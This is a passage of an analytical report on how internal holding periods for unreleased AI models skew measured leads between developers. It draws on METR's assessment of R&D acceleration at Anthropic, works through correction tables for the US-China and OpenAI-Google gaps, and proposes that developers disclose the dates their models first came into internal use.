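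A few outside evaluators and government testers have this kind of access, as do the developers. They mostly publish findings about danger or the speed of research, and mention dates only in passing.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest inside view so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The benchmark data included unreleased models. METR did not test those models or ask to, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so it relied on Anthropic's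 own scores.

METR dated an unreleased model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. That date is a good milestone for measuring leads, and it exists even for models the company never plans to sell, such as Model 2.

METR used the dates to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not how far Anthropic led other developers. On the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. After weighing this with everything else they saw, most of the METR team judged that, on tasks with clear specifications, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

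If that is right, each month that a developer holds back a model now hides about twice as many points as before. Anthropic's trend line, fitted to its models up to Claude Opus 4.6, rose by 13.6 AECI points a year, so a three-month hold used to hide about 3.4 points. At 1.9 times that rate, it would hide about 6.5. The distortion may keep growing, since Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

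The AECI's results also depend on which developers' models are included. This matters more for measuring leads than for measuring speed, because a lead requires both developers' models on one scale. When METR included other developers' models, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. At Anthropic's old rate, a two-point error in a score would move the date by almost two months, and at the new rate by about one.

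Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. None of these is a date of first internal use, so Anthropic may object less to publishing dates than methods. This is a guess, because METR warns that some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing something.

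The episode also shows why a developer's own summary isn't enough. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. Similarly, a company could truthfully say that its staff had a model "in early 2026" and leave two or three months of uncertainty.

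METR reviewed that report too, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. An ECI score for the best model Anthropic had on 15 July, compared with K3's 157.3, would show how far K3 was behind Anthropic's internal frontier that week.

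### What government testers and Google can see

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of state-of-the-art models that were not yet public, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Developers sometimes gave it versions with weaker safeguards so that it could look for national security risks. Google's and xAI's announcements give no minimum for how long they held their models before release, but both companies have agreements with CAISI, so the date it received each model would provide one. However, CAISI based its estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro on trend lines through released models, so its early access did not correct that figure.

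The UK's AI Security Institute also tests some models early, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* focuses on models released between 2022 and October 2025, along with some open-source models to show how capabilities spread. METR's regular work is also limited to released models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, presents METR's latest capability results, which come from public models only.

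Evaluators sometimes disclose dates. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Lucas Sato, who worked on the evaluation, listed what METR had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He gave the interim report's date, 1 August 2025, and METR had already published the date it first got the model. In this case at least, OpenAI doesn't seem to have wanted to keep the dates secret.

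Google DeepMind has an internal capability index. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that the index had risen at a steady rate, and that Google credited the above-trend score of its new Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. If Anthropic has doubled its pace while Google has kept a steady one, the internal gap has moved in Anthropic's favour. But the rate of progress doesn't show when either company reached a given capability. To find the size of the gap, an analyst would need both companies' models scored on the same tests, with an internal date for each model.

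### Results announced from unreleased models

Developers sometimes reveal a capability by announcing what an unreleased model has done. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. OpenAI therefore had a model with this capability by May 2026 at the latest, regardless of when it released that model or a successor.

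A famous problem is a poor test of when a follower caught up with the leader. Once a proof is public, a rival's model can learn it from its training data, so nobody can find out when the rival would have solved the problem unaided. A single success may also depend partly on luck or an enormous amount of computation, whereas a benchmark averages over many tasks.

A result that two developers reach independently is more useful. OpenAI and Anthropic produced one in October 2026, when each refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve a certain kind of logic problem. The New York Times' *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) dates OpenAI's release to 26 October. Anthropic wrote in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with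 no human input.

Anthropic's apparent ten-day lead is the gap between an internal date, 16 October, and OpenAI's release date, 26 October. It therefore includes whatever time OpenAI spent checking and writing up its result, which came with a machine-checked proof. If that work took more than ten days, OpenAI's model reached the result first.

### Access to one side only

Better access to Alder can't fix the one-sided correction, because the figure still includes the time Birch held its model before release. In a comparison of GPT-5 and Kimi K2.6, for example, METR's dates cover only OpenAI's side.

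American officials risk overstating their country's lead whenever they compare an unreleased American model that CAISI has tested with a Chinese model that anyone can download. They have good reason to think that public scores understate American ability, but they can't tell how much the scores also understate Chinese ability. A Chinese official with access to Moonshot's unreleased models would risk overstating China's position in the same way.

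No Chinese developer appears to have given an outside evaluator comparable access and let it publish the results. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Amazon makes an open-weight model, Ergo, so open-weight developers can grant this kind of access. The obstacle is that the open-weight developers closest to the frontier are Chinese, while the evaluators with the most access are American or British.

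### A corrected range for the American lead

Without internal dates for both sides, an analyst can at best give a range. The table starts from measured leads of four months, Epoch AI's average gap for open-weight models in early 2026, and eight months, CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It adds the leader's holding period and subtracts the follower's. Each cell shows the true lead in months, first for a measured lead of four months and then for eight.

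| Leader's holding period | Follower holds 0 months | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | **5 or 9** | **4 or 8** | **3 or 7** | 2 or 6 ? |
| 2 months | **6 or 10** | **5 or 9** | **4 or 8** | 3 or 7 ? |
| 3 months | 7 or 11 * | 6 or 10 * | 5 or 9 * | 4 or 8 ? |
| 4 months | 8 or 12 * | 7 or 11 * | 6 or 10 * | 5 or 9 ? |

The bold combinations fit the known dates best. Most documented American holds have minimum lengths of between a week and a month, and OpenAI seems to have held the finished GPT-6 Astra for four to nine weeks before its first customers got it. An asterisk marks combinations that need an unusually long hold by the leader. Such holds occurred with o3 and between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, but these combinations should be used only when the follower has matched a model held that long. A question mark means the follower held its model longer than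 its release schedule suggests. Moonshot's schedule leaves room for a hold of at most 83 days with Kimi K2.6, and Z.ai's for less than two months with GLM-5 and GLM-5.1.

The evidence for the columns is much weaker than the evidence for the rows because it comes from launch schedules, which would have been misleading for Anthropic.

For the bold combinations, a measured lead of four months means a true lead of three to six, and a measured lead of eight means a true lead of seven to ten. The correction adds only half a month on average. People who are sure that hidden American models add several months to the lead are therefore assuming that the leader holds its models back for a long time, that the follower holds its models back very briefly, or both.

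The choice of benchmarks matters more. It moved the estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro by six months, from two to eight, and estimates from public and private benchmarks differ by about four months. For each measured lead, the bold combinations in the table give results that span three months. The span reaches six months only when the combinations with weak support are included. With both kinds of uncertainty, the true lead could be anywhere from three to ten months, and more than half of that range comes from not knowing which measured lead to start with.

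### OpenAI and Google

Between two American developers the measured lead can be so short that the holding periods decide who was first. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's model a score of 53, the same as GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI's first customers got Astra on 3 September 2026. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced Google's model on 30 September, when it was going out to selected users, and Kavukcuoglu opened it to everyone on 13 October. From first outside users to first outside users, OpenAI's measured lead is 27 days. (Counting from Astra's first customers to Argon's general release would give 40 days, but that mixes two milestones.)

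OpenAI had a version of Astra at least 27 days before those first customers did, and had the finished model at most about nine weeks before them. Google has not published such dates. The table gives OpenAI's true lead in days, where a negative number means Google had this level of ability first.

| OpenAI held Astra for | Google held Argon for 0 days | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
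| 27 days | 54 | 24 | −6 | −36 |
| 63 days | 90 | 60 | 30 | 0 |

The true lead could be anywhere from 90 days in OpenAI's favor to 36 days in Google's, a range more than four times the measured lead. If OpenAI held its model for the shorter estimated time, Google would have been first if it had held Argon for more than 54 days. Nothing public rules that out, and Google's release schedule doesn't settle it, since Argon was its first proprietary model above the smaller Flash class in over seven months. The scores and launch dates therefore indicate that customers could use this level of ability from OpenAI about a month sooner, but not which company's researchers had it first.

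Even if better benchmarks showed that the two models were exactly equal, the missing date at Google would still leave three months of uncertainty under these assumptions.

### What developers would have to disclose

Developers could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing the date on which a model became available to most of their employees. They should also publish the scores of the version employees had that day, on tests that outsiders can also run, and the dates on which the first outside customers and then the general public got access. Anthropic has already published something close to this for Mythos Preview, but its February date is for an early version and most of its scores are for the final one.

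Both developers have to disclose their dates, or the correction will again be one-sided. If each date is accurate to within a week, the estimated lead will be off by at most two weeks. That would be far less than the three-month spread in the bold part of the first table, though disclosure would not address the choice of benchmarks.

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers. Of these, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, and almost all favoured transparency measures. One called internal-only use a big risk factor "because there's just less information". Some expected leaks and a culture of boasting to reveal capabilities anyway. Leaks and boasts do provide dates for capabilities, but mostly dates that make the developer look good, and only for models that someone wants to discuss.

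The main objection is commercial secrecy. Anthropic said its redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. This is a serious argument for hiding training methods or the results of failed experiments, but a much weaker one for hiding a date. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published parameter counts and, for some models, the number of training tokens, which are more useful to a rival than the week when staff started using the model.

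Scores for models that are still private are more sensitive. Rivals can learn from them what is possible and how soon to expect it, and thieves can learn that there is a new model worth stealing. A government might also not want adversaries to know how capable its country's best model is. Publishing an internal lead could push the companies that are behind to cut corners on safety, or, if the lead is small, push the leading company to do so.

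Delaying disclosure would address most of these objections. Measuring a backward-looking lead requires internal dates only for models that both developers have already released, and by then the leader's matching model is usually several months old. Each developer could publish the date of first internal use on release day, in the model's system card or technical report. Measuring the forward-looking gap would still require information about unreleased models, where the case for secrecy is strongest. Companies could give those dates and scores to an evaluator in confidence, and the evaluator could publish only the number of months between two developers.

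Someone would also have to check the dates. A company that wants to appear ahead can date internal use from the first successful test run, while one that wants to avoid questions about unreleased models can date it from when every employee has a login. An evaluator with access to usage records could check when use began, but developers grant this access voluntarily and can narrow it. Partway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

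METR or CAISI could probably check American developers' usage records under arrangements much like their existing ones. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have no obvious reason to open their records to either, but they could still state a date of first internal use in their technical reports. An unverified date would be weaker evidence than one METR had checked, but it would at least replace the assumption that these companies release every model the day it is ready.
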